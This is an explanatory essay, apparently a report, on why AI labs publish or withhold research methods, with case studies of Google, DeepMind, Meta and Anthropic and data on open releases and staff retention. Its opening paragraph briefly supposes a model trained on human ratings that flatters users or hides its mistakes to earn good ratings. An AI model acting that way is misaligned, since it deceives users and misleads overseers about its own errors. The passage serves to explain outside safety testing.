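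Outsiders can test a finished model without knowing how a company trained it, but knowing this often helps them decide where to look for problems. Suppose a company trains its model by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A researcher who knows this might check whether the model flatters users or hides its mistakes, since both could earn good ratings.

Publication can also help defenders prepare for attacks that would happen anyway. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and published the code and later the weights so that others could develop defences. The team argued that malicious groups would easily build such a model themselves. The team's results were mixed, however. Once a detection program had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch unless the program could train on many new examples.

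Cryptographers have long relied on public attacks to decide which codes to trust. The cryptographer Matthew Green said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Open research would then expose bad choices before everyone depended on them. Anthropic's paper on HAWK did this for a scheme that nobody was yet using.

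#### Sharing safety techniques

If one lab learns how to stop its models from deceiving people and keeps the technique secret, its competitors' models may still deceive people. A lab that fears a careless rival therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety methods, and usually gives up little of its lead by doing so. Bostrom thought this kind of openness was clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else, and OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's policy both allow it.

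A safety technique can also make a model more useful, which complicates the case for withholding methods. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, hoping it would help make advanced systems do what people want. OpenAI later used the approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which greatly intensified the commercial race. A lab that refused to publish anything that might improve capabilities would have had to withhold this method, and other labs would have had more trouble training their models to behave as intended.

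#### Preventing a concentration of power

A lab that keeps a decisive advance secret might gain enormous power over everyone else. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few people create human-level AI and choose its values. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI. He argued in 2015 that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest.

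Publishing methods makes it harder for one company to stay far ahead. Bostrom accepted this, but he doubted that having many powerful AI systems would make the world safe. If their developers all used the same published design, the systems might share the same dangerous flaw. Several independent groups would also find it harder to agree on limits than one group would to set its own. And because training is expensive, publishing mainly spreads power to other rich companies and governments.

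Altman still warns against letting a few companies control very powerful AI. He proposes putting AI products in the hands of as many people as possible. This spreads the benefits of using AI, but the company running the product can still change or withdraw it, and its customers can't build a replacement.

Companies could allow more outside scrutiny without publishing their methods. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators the kind of access its own risk assessors have. These evaluators may learn things that would never appear in a paper. But a few evaluators can't try as many ideas as a whole research field, and their access doesn't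 help other organisations catch up.

### How soon others would find the same method

Much of the disagreement is about how long a method would stay secret. Suppose defenders need 12 months to fix a weakness, and attackers would discover it on their own after nine. If the lab publishes everything today, attackers can exploit the weakness for 12 months. If it warns defenders privately and withholds the details, attackers can exploit it for only the last three months. Publishing would be better only if it attracted enough help to cut the repair time to less than three months. If the lab tells nobody, defenders may not start the repair until after the first attack, and attackers again have 12 months.

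Supporters of withholding a method must assume that others will take long enough to find it to give defenders or safety researchers useful time. A lab might argue that it may as well publish because someone else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because every lab could use it as an excuse, and they suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow. That is a sensible way to design a shared rule, but a single American lab cannot make DeepSeek follow it, so withholding a method may only delay publication until a competitor finds it.

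The arguments for openness depend on different assumptions about how quickly others would discover an unpublished method. Secrecy fails to stop misuse if attackers would soon find the method themselves, and publication then helps most if defenders would otherwise take longer to find it. The argument that publication spreads power depends on slower discovery. If competitors would find a method within weeks, keeping it secret could not give one company lasting control, and publishing it would do little to spread power.

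In his argument about pausing, Bostrom also assumes that a secretive lab can keep a substantial lead, as do people who fear a concentration of power. The two sides disagree about whether one lab with a long lead is more dangerous than many labs in a close race, and their answers depend largely on how much they trust the leader.

The few available examples suggest that secrets last for months or perhaps about a year, though none is a clean test. The Brown students needed about six months to copy GPT-2, with OpenAI's paper to guide them. Google and Anthropic had models comparable to GPT-4 about a year after OpenAI withheld its design, but they may have used different methods. A year would be enough for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example, and for Anthropic and OpenAI to replace their own vulnerable encryption, but probably not for every bank, hospital and government office to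 replace theirs.

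## Does openness last once research earns money?

Sceptics think AI labs published their methods because doing so lost them little business. In the 2010s Google and Facebook used AI to improve search, advertising and photo tagging, but hardly anyone sold an AI model as a product. A rival that copied a published translation method took few customers from the company that developed it. If the sceptics are right, labs are likely to stop publishing their most useful methods once customers start paying for the results.

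### Companies that could afford to share

LeCun, a strong defender of open research, has pointed out that the famous open corporate labs, such as those of Bell, IBM and Xerox, belonged to companies that dominated their markets. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, ran most of the American telephone system until 1984. Its scientists could publish their work on the transistor without losing phone customers, because most of those customers had no other phone company to switch to. IBM had a similar hold on mainframe computers, and Xerox on photocopiers.

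A dominant company also keeps more of the benefit when its whole market grows. If published research makes a type of product more useful and customers spend an extra $100 million a year on it, a company with 80% of the market collects about $80 million of that. A company with 10% collects about $10 million, and its competitors collect the rest.

Dominance can also make a company slow to use its own ideas, so it loses less by giving them away. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) describes how IBM invented a simpler kind of computer processor, known as RISC, in 1975 and set it aside because it served no business purpose. Researchers at Berkeley took up the idea five years later with government money, and nearly every smartphone now uses such a processor. Openness was not always voluntary, either. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case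 by agreeing to let other American companies use its existing patents, mostly for free.

Google's position in the 2010s was similar. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do speculative research with less worry about revenue. But market share alone did not keep Google open. It began to restrict its papers in 2023, when it still handled about nine in ten web searches but ChatGPT looked capable of taking some of them. Managers probably have to believe their company's position is safe, as well as strong, before they are comfortable helping competitors.

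### A Google researcher's list of reasons

Brian Lee, who had worked on machine learning for smell at Google Brain, wrote *Why did Google Brain exist?* (Modern Descartes, 2023) to explain why a search company paid people like him about ten times what a university would for research with no obvious product. He drafted the essay in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and published it in April 2023, after Google had laid him off and merged Brain with DeepMind.

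| Reason to fund open-ended research | How it helped Google | Lee's view of it by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige | A few famous researchers made it easier to hire thousands of machine learning engineers | Still valid, but worth less while companies were cutting recruitment |
| Breakthroughs | Researchers who chose their own projects produced TensorFlow, Google's AI chips and the Transformer | Weaker, because business managers were taking more control |
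| A technical lead | Competitors had needed 5 to 10 years to match earlier Google systems such as MapReduce | Lost, because PyTorch and Nvidia's chips overtook Google's within a few years |
| Growth of the whole field | Published work on language drew in other researchers, and Google could use the results at enormous scale | "Almost certainly dead" |
| Experts on call | Google could respond quickly to a surprise from elsewhere | About to be tested, though the experts might leave if Google cancelled their projects |
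| New industries | AI might let Google enter fields such as health care | Weaker, because companies in those fields learned AI more easily than Google learned their business |

Most of these are reasons to do research, which Google could have kept secret. Lee gives three reasons for publishing: prestige, researchers' ability to quit and take their knowledge with them, and growth of the field. The second is a weak argument for publishing immediately. People do carry secrets out of a company, as Arrow warned in 1962, but if the researchers who understand a method stay for another year, the company may get a year's lead.

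Lee calls the argument about growth the "catalyst theory". Google wanted computers to understand language better, and few other companies had both the computing power and the products to offer the results to a billion people. Any advance in the field was therefore likely to help Google, whoever made it. He thinks this applied to the Transformer and an earlier Google paper on translation, from 2014.

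The theory stopped working when a competitor could profit in the same way. Suppose Google spends $10 million on a method and publishes it, which adds $30 million to its own profits and $50 million to Microsoft's. In what Lee calls peacetime, Google only compares its $30 million gain with the $10 million cost, so publishing is worthwhile. In wartime, it also has to worry about the $50 million, because Microsoft can spend that money attacking Google's search business. Lee argued that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI had put Google in wartime.

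Lee was guessing at the motives of executives he did not work with, and someone who has just lost his job may be inclined to think the good times are over. He was too pessimistic in expecting Google to settle for being a good second in AI research. Axios notes that by the end of 2025, Google's Gemini model had pushed OpenAI into a "code red" effort to keep up. But his account of publishing is convincing because it explains why the same company, with many of the same scientists, could sensibly publish in 2017 and refuse to in 2023.

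### What a six-month lead is worth

The effect of revenue on the decision is easiest to see with some illustrative numbers. Suppose a new training method makes a company's models slightly better, and that this adds 2% to the revenue the company earns for as long as its competitors lack the method. If the company keeps it secret, they need six months to catch up. The value of secrecy is then:

*extra share of revenue × annual revenue × length of the lead in years*

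The cost of secrecy in this example is the lost wage discount, which for the lab of 200 researchers was $20 million a year, or $10 million over six months.

| | Small AI business | Large AI business |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Revenue over six months | $25 million | $25 billion |
| Value of keeping the method secret | $0.5 million | $500 million |
| Saving on wages from allowing publication | $10 million | $10 million |
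| More profitable choice | Publish, by $9.5 million | Withhold, by $490 million |

The wage saving from publishing equals the value of a single method at annual revenue of $1 billion. The large company probably has more researchers, but it would need 10,000 of them, at the same saving per researcher, to save $500 million in wages. The comparison also favors openness, because it sets the total saving from a policy of publishing, $10 million, against the $500 million value of only one method.

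Several things could make secrecy less valuable. If there is a 50% chance that competitors already have the method, the expected gain falls to $250 million. Most papers describe techniques worth far less than 2% of revenue, and many are worth nothing to a competitor. Counting only wages leaves out what a lab might lose if its best people resigned, which could be much more than $10 million.

A company can also get most of both sets of benefits by publishing late. Suppose that researchers accept a six-month embargo in exchange for a fifth of their wage discount back. The large company keeps the $500 million lead and still saves $8 million on wages. A commercially minded lab would therefore delay its most valuable papers and publish the rest promptly, and it would still look fairly open if judged only by its number of papers.

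### Why patents don't solve the problem

A company could publish immediately and keep its lead if patents stopped competitors from using the research, as they do reasonably well for drugs. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), cites Nur Ahmed, who has studied why companies publish AI research. Ahmed says drug companies can protect published findings with patents, whereas AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance.

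Google applied for patents on some aspects of the Transformer, but the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told Xu that nobody pays Google for the technology, even though the whole industry depends on it.

A patent on a training method is hard to enforce, partly because a rival can use the method unnoticed in its own data centre, whereas a drug's packaging names the active ingredient. A court can order the rival to hand over its records, but the patent owner first needs reasonable grounds for suing.

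Patents on AI methods are also harder to obtain and easier to avoid. Many advances in training are essentially equations, and neither American nor European law allows a patent on mathematics as such. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Companies get around this by describing their inventions as specific technical improvements, but this makes the patents narrower, so a competitor can avoid them by changing the method a little. A lab can test a variation on attention in days, whereas changing a drug molecule usually means repeating years of clinical trials.

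Patent offices also commonly take two years or more to grant a patent, which is too slow to protect a six-month lead. Large technology companies each own thousands of patents, so one that sues another can expect a countersuit. Google can use its Transformer patents to defend itself in such a suit, even if it never earns a fee from them.

Applying for a patent normally makes the invention public after 18 months, so a company that expects a method to stay valuable for longer may prefer to treat it as a trade secret. The law protects a trade secret from theft for as long as it stays secret, but not from a competitor who works out the same method independently. To get this protection in the United States, a company must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. That gives its lawyers a reason to control what employees and visitors say.

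The same concern now affects outside research on a lab's models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what independent evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Evaluators who examine how a company trains or monitors its models may learn things that a competitor would pay for, so this worry may be genuine. But commercial secrecy can then limit what the public learns about a model's safety as well as how the company built it.

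### New rules at Google and DeepMind

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, Jeff Dean told a quarterly meeting of Google's researchers that the company would now publish their papers only after turning the research into products. The Washington Post learned this from two people who knew about the meeting, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Until then, Dean had run his department rather like a university and encouraged researchers to publish prolifically.

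Dean said the reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. But Google had known since at least 2018 that OpenAI was building on the Transformer, because OpenAI said so in its papers. Google changed the rule only when OpenAI had a product that threatened search, which is almost exactly what the sceptics would predict.

The rule ties each paper to a product, so it could delay some research briefly and permanently block work that never becomes a product. Google does not seem to have applied the rule to everything. At the end of 2024, its researchers published Titans, a new design that gives a language model a longer-term memory. Nobody had yet shown that Titans worked better than existing designs in a frontier model, so Google published the idea without knowing how much it was worth.

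Google DeepMind, which absorbed Brain in April 2023, later adopted more detailed restrictions. The Financial Times reported on them in April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former research scientists, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) summarizes the report. DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. "Strategic" papers on generative AI were held for six months before publication.

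Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad beside other models. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." These accounts rely on the memories of staff, some of whom had left and may have had grievances. The word "strategic" could also cover anything from a handful of papers to most of the important ones. But two things support the story: it drew on seven people, a good number for reporting of this kind, and it gave a specific length for the embargo, six months.

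The embargo makes sense when a new method gives a lab only a short lead, because DeepMind keeps the method to itself while it is most valuable and still gets some credit for publishing it later. DeepMind loses little follow-on research by waiting, since Shvadron found that such research took years to show up in a company's patents. The individual researcher may lose more. Several labs often pursue the same idea, so another group can easily publish first during those six months, and the DeepMind author then gets much less recognition.

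Protecting a lead can't explain all of the restrictions. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the researchers, DeepMind also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing it would have given OpenAI useful information about its own product, but it would also have embarrassed a competitor, which Google might have welcomed. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a public quarrel, or to discourage OpenAI from publishing the same kind of paper about Gemini. Once managers review papers for commercial reasons, they can also block papers that are merely awkward.

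DeepMind's work on proteins shows a similar change outside language models. In 2021 it published the method and code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More than two million researchers have used it, and it later won DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a share of a Nobel Prize. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it described the method but withheld the code. By then a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to design drugs. Scientists complained, and DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. This was a much smaller retreat from openness than the one in language models, possibly because academic biologists were an important audience and could put pressure on the company.

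### Meta, from FAIR to Muse

FAIR had gone further than Google by requiring its researchers to publish. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had required an additional review of the lab's papers. Two people described the change, and six said some members of FAIR saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pressing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

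Meta disputed this. According to Heise, a spokesperson called research one of the main pillars of its AI group and said, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". The two accounts could both be true, because an extra review can delay papers or discourage people from starting projects that might not pass, even if no paper is ever rejected. Still, only two years earlier LeCun had said that letting others use Meta's AI had no commercial downside, and it is hard to see why a company that believed this would want the review.

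Meta's next main models were also much less open than Llama. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which at launch ran only in Meta's own apps and in a private test for selected partners. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, which any customer could use. Meta did not release the weights, and *Life After Llama* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta said it had made training more efficient, the sort of claim a research paper would have explained.

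The Decoder linked the decision to Meta's enormous spending on computing and staff, which must eventually pay for itself. Meta said it hoped to make later versions open. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer under a licence that allows almost any use. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a home computer with a single graphics processor. 0dev later reported that Meta was hinting it might also release Spark's weights.

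The strongest Muse models came out in October and were closed. Meta offered Muse Wonder to programmers through a connection to its servers and through its coding product, Muse Code (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). Muse Wonder Full, the more capable version, went only to Muse Code subscribers. In explaining how it scaled up the models, Meta names the data centre where it trained them and says it built on earlier work in two stages of training, but it does not give their size, design or training data.

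The announcement does contain one research finding. Meta compared its models on tasks it had emphasized in the later stage of training and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the other tasks than an earlier Muse model with the same score on the emphasized tasks would have. Meta credits its larger and stronger base model, meaning the model before that later stage. A competitor can learn from this that a bigger base model is worth paying for, but not how to train one.

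Zuckerberg's argument that open releases do not undercut Meta's revenue no longer applies to its best model, Muse Wonder, because Meta now sells access to it. The argument still applies to a small model like Glimmer, which few people would pay much for and which may bring in developers who later become customers. Meta still dominates social media and makes large profits from advertising, so it could afford to be as open as it was in 2023, but it now has more to sell.

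### How much AI companies publish

The three labs in the newspaper accounts may not be typical of the industry. The broadest recent count comes from a July 2026 study by John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford, and his colleagues. Xu reports that the study covered all 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. In 2015 Ioannidis was the first to publicly question why the blood-testing company Theranos had no peer-reviewed research, and he wanted to know if AI companies followed a similar pattern.

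The team counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding author, which usually means the company led the work. They found 2,077 papers. Of these, 1,389 had gone through peer review and 688 were preprints, which authors put online without peer review. More than half of the companies had never led a paper. In 2025 the companies accounted for about one in a thousand AI papers worldwide.

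A few companies did nearly all the influential work. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received almost 40%. Even at OpenAI, only eight of about 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

These figures show that publishing is rare among valuable AI start-ups, but not that it has declined. Many of the 317 companies build products on other people's models and may have no new methods to publish. The study also excludes the publicly traded companies Google, Meta and Microsoft, which published much of the research that made openness look normal. Much of OpenAI's large share of citations comes from older work, such as its 2020 paper on GPT-3 and its 2021 paper on linking images with text. Citation counts can therefore make a company look open years after it has changed its policy.

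Counting only papers led by a company author excludes much joint work with universities, and Ahmed and Wahed found that joint papers made up most of the growth in company publishing up to 2019. The team also did not count blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face told Xu that many AI companies now announce their research this way because peer review can take months or years. He thinks it matters more whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check and build on its work than where it publishes.

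Even a perfect count of each lab's papers would miss most of the change. In 2024 Daniel Zhang, who helped set up an index of AI companies' transparency at Stanford, told Albergotti that big technology companies were still publishing a lot of papers, but that they were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked. If a lab that writes 100 papers a year withholds the five that would help competitors most, its count falls by only 5%, but its competitors may lose most of what they wanted to read.

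Embargoes are even harder to see in publication counts. If a lab with steady output starts delaying every paper by six months, its count drops for half a year and then returns to normal, even though every paper still comes out six months late. A lab that is hiring quickly might show no drop at all.

### When companies give models away

Researchers can measure the release of weights more easily than the disclosure of methods, because a model is either available for download or it isn't. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, used this to test whether companies become less open when they have more to lose. The study covers 86 language models with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. In simplified form, Habibi estimated:

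*P(open) = α + β(Q − Q\*) + controls*

Here *Q* is the model's score out of 100, and *Q\** is the score of the best open model available when the model came out, so *Q* − *Q\** is the model's lead. Habibi found that *β* was about −0.01, so each additional 10 points of lead went with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance of an open release.

The quality of the model made almost no difference once Habibi accounted for the model's lead over open models. We would expect this if companies care about revenue, because even a very good model is worth little when people can get an equally good one for free, so its owner may as well give it away. The result also suggests that companies will keep releasing better models, provided that someone else has already released something similar. OpenAI's move from the open GPT-2 to the closed GPT-3 fits this pattern, because GPT-3 was far ahead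 of any open model at the time.

The result is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. A company that plans to sell its model may decide to keep it closed first, then gain a lead by spending more on training. The study also concerns weights, which a company can release while saying little about its methods. But a company whose method gives it a large lead faces the same problem, so a similar relationship seems likely for papers.

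Companies were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than non-profit developers to release a model. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other companies, all else being equal. That supports LeCun's point about dominant firms. These three had profitable products that could use better AI, while a start-up such as Anthropic had little to sell except its models. The data predate the Muse models, so they can't show whether Meta's change has weakened the difference.

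Habibi also built a theoretical model of the choice, in which dominance has a more complicated effect. Openness is most profitable for a company that owns some, but not nearly all, of the products in which the technology is useful. A company that opens its AI model can use outsiders' free improvements in its own products, while one that keeps it closed can charge other companies for access straight away. A company with few products gains little from the improvements, so it prefers to charge for access. A company that owns nearly every relevant product doesn't need outsiders, because its own staff already do most of the relevant work.

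The example of Bell Labs is consistent with this, because AT&T dominated telephones but not the uses of the transistor, which soon included radios, hearing aids and computers. The large AI companies are in a similar position. Habibi sorted patent applications on computer-generated language by the technologies they involved, and IBM, which had filed the most, had filed in no more than a quarter of the categories. Outsiders could therefore find many uses for a language model that none of the big companies would have developed.

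There is some evidence that language-model researchers respond to an open release. Habibi compared about 6,400 of them with 4,800 programmers outside AI in the weeks around Meta's first Llama release in February 2023. The researchers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then rose. Habibi interprets this cautiously because their activity was already rising somewhat before the release. OpenAI also launched GPT-4 less than three weeks later, which gave them another reason to be busy.

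### Openness without dominance

Small companies have sometimes shared valuable methods too. Habibi cites the economist Robert Allen's work on the iron makers of Cleveland, in the north of England, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces in the nineteenth century. Builders of steam engines shared improvements in a similar way after 1800. Progress in both industries depended on expensive trial and error, so each firm could learn a great deal from the others' experiments. No firm was dominant, and all of them sold the product that the shared methods improved.

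Chinese AI labs now share their methods similarly while selling access to their models. They are a limited counterexample to the claim that only dominant companies can sustain openness, because they share mainly while behind the American leaders. The Cleveland iron makers are a better counterexample, although an iron maker could not win most of the world's customers by getting a better furnace six months early. An AI company with the best model might win that many, since it can serve new customers almost anywhere as soon as it has enough chips.

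LeCun is trying something similar with AMI Labs, a Paris company he founded in January 2026. It has no dominant market position to protect it, but it publishes research as part of its strategy, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. The company is developing models that learn how the physical world works, for machines such as drones and driverless taxis. Few competitors make money from this approach yet, so AMI Labs is publishing under much the same conditions as FAIR did in 2013.

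## Do researchers leave labs that stop publishing?

In 2016 LeCun said that a company ruins its scientists' careers if it stops them from describing their work. If many researchers still agree, a lab that restricts papers should lose people or have to pay them more to stay. Google DeepMind is the obvious lab to check, because it built its reputation on published research and then tightened its publication rules.

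### DeepMind's shrinking lead in hiring

The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track scientists' and engineers' careers. In August 2026 it gave Fortune an analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 of these people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for every one who left by the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Zeki recorded no steeper drop for a major AI lab in any region.

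Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions for research-minded staff.

But the ratio can fall without anyone extra leaving. If a lab's staff grows by a share *g* in a year while a share *d* leaves, the lab has to hire *g* + *d*, so:

*hires per leaver = (g + d) / d = 1 + g/d*

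Suppose 5% of a lab's staff leave every year. If the lab grows by 55% a year, it hires 12 people for each one who leaves. If its growth slows to 5%, it hires two. The ratio would also fall from 12 to two at a lab that grows by a steady 22% a year while the share of staff leaving each year rises from 2% to 22%. Only the second lab has trouble keeping people, although the first may have grown more slowly because candidates were turning it down.

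The starting point may also be too high. Google merged its Brain lab into DeepMind in April 2023, and if Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, they would have inflated that quarter's ratio. DeepMind's share of European hiring may have fallen simply because total hiring grew. If DeepMind had hired the same number of people every year while the region's total grew to 2.6 times its old level, its share would have fallen just as far. Hurd said Microsoft and Meta were taking some of DeepMind's share, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing in Europe.

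DeepMind was probably still gaining specialists in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound, though more slowly than it gained people in fields such as robotics. Zeki describes a net loss of these specialists, who made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, 100 leavers would have included about 19 of these specialists and 200 joiners about 31.

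### What the people who left complained about

Famous researchers have been leaving. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August Jeff Dean, who had announced Google's first restrictions on papers in 2023, left with three other senior researchers to found the start-up Discovery Loop.

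Three current and two former DeepMind employees explained the recent departures to Nolan. They mentioned large cash offers from competitors, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, sinking morale, and shares in companies about to go public. They did not mention publishing. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

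That complaint is about the choice of research problems, but it is hard to separate from publishing, because a company that wants its scientists to improve a commercial model is likely both to direct their work more closely and to restrict their papers. Of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July that the lab had moved most of those authors to other projects over the preceding year, many related to Gemini. A protein researcher who has to work on a chatbot loses the chance to work on their chosen problem, which matters even if DeepMind publishes every paper on time.

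Shazeer had the opposite complaint. He first left Google in 2021 because it was too slow to turn his chatbot into a product, according to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*. He came back in 2024, when Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology. By then, Google had begun to restrict papers. Neither Shazeer nor Jumper has publicly explained his latest move. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that Jumper left for money and suspects that he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic.

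### Departures before the embargo

DeepMind was losing people well before April 2025, when the Financial Times reported its six-month embargo on some papers. *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023) found that 16 former employees had started companies in the previous 12 months, compared with seven the year before. Sid Jayakumar, who had left after seven years to found a start-up, said morale was low among some of the more research-minded staff because of the new focus on products. Another scientist had left partly because he doubted that his fundamental research would survive.

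Arthur Mensch, who left to co-found the French lab Mistral, told Smith's publication, Sifted, that DeepMind was "not innovative enough". Another founder wanted to release products and get feedback faster than a large listed company would allow. None of the people Smith quotes complained about restrictions on publishing papers. However, Google had already begun to restrict papers in February 2023, so these departures can't show what would have happened with no restrictions.

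Google had also lost important researchers while it was publishing freely. According to Smith, twenty of the researchers behind its milestone papers had left over the previous eight years to found companies or join other AI labs. Their papers had probably helped them find investors and jobs.

SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that engineers were nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as in the other direction. The report appeared in May 2025, weeks after news of the embargo, but its data on the AI labs covered 2023 and 2024. SignalFire called the scale of the shift striking but acknowledged that DeepMind was larger and had more long-serving staff. The difference in size alone can produce such a ratio. If DeepMind had 5,000 engineers and Anthropic had 500, and 2% of each group moved to the other company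 in a year, 100 people would move to Anthropic and 10 to DeepMind.

SignalFire also found that 78% of DeepMind's recruits were still there after two years, a share almost as high as Anthropic's. In April 2025, Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) predicted that Google's concentration of talent would make the company dominant in language models. Google then employed 35% of the leading developers of these models, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025).

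Zeki may have missed the problem because it looked at where talented people already worked, which changes slowly even when many have started to leave. Or the decline may have become much steeper after April 2025. The two ratios in Nolan's article are more than three years apart, so they don't show when most of the fall happened. The embargo can't have started the departures, but it may have added to them.

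### Anthropic's success without publishing its methods

Anthropic is the main counterexample to the idea that labs must publish to attract researchers. It generally withholds capability research, yet Zeki found that in 2025 it hired 22 people for every one who left. Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, more than to any other destination, while 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

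| Lab | Research and engineering hires per leaver (Zeki) | Annual growth of that staff (Zeki) | Employees still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | Not reported | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 27% | 78% |

Much of Anthropic's ratio of hires to leavers comes from its growth. With growth of 152% and 22 hires per leaver, the formula implies that about 7% of its research and engineering staff left in a year. A lab that lost people at the same rate but grew by 27%, as DeepMind did, would have a ratio of only about 5 to 1. The calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. By the same method, OpenAI lost about 21%, so Anthropic does seem unusually good at keeping people as well as hiring them.

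The figure of 22 also depends on who is counted. According to SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers only two to three times as fast as they lost them. That report covers a wide range of software engineers, which may explain some of the gap. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to judge because they are still small and new.

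Still, 39% of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which someone leaving in order to publish their methods would be unlikely to choose. About 40% went somewhere other than the three named companies. Some of them may have moved to universities or more open start-ups, so publication could matter a lot to a minority.

Anthropic's experience is also weaker evidence about labs that change their rules. Anthropic adopted its policy early, so most of its staff knew about it when they joined. Many of DeepMind's longer-serving employees joined when it published almost everything. People may happily take a job where they can't publish, but still resent losing the freedom to publish in a job they already have. Anthropic also lets its safety researchers publish a great deal, so some of its staff have given up very little.

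### Pay, shares, computing power and mission

Pay may have grown so much that publishing matters less. In 2023 an investor told Smith that recruiters were offering DeepMind researchers salaries of $700,000 to $800,000. On a salary of $750,000, a wage discount of 13 to 25%, the range in Stern's study of biologists, would be roughly $100,000 to $190,000 a year. By 2025 Meta was offering researchers at other labs as much as $100 million, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Someone who values publishing at $190,000 a year would give it little weight when considering such an offer.

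Researchers might value publishing more as their pay rises, because they have less need for extra money. A highly paid researcher who would give up a quarter of any salary to publish would need a huge raise to accept secrecy. Secretive labs should then have to pay much more to hire, but the evidence that they do is weak. Meta, which made the biggest offers, had been more open than most of the labs it was trying to recruit from. It seems to have paid so much because it had fallen behind.

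Anthropic didn't match those offers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused because paying more to the people Meta had approached would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. Amodei said employees were staying anyway. He had an incentive to say so, but SignalFire's retention figures support his claim.

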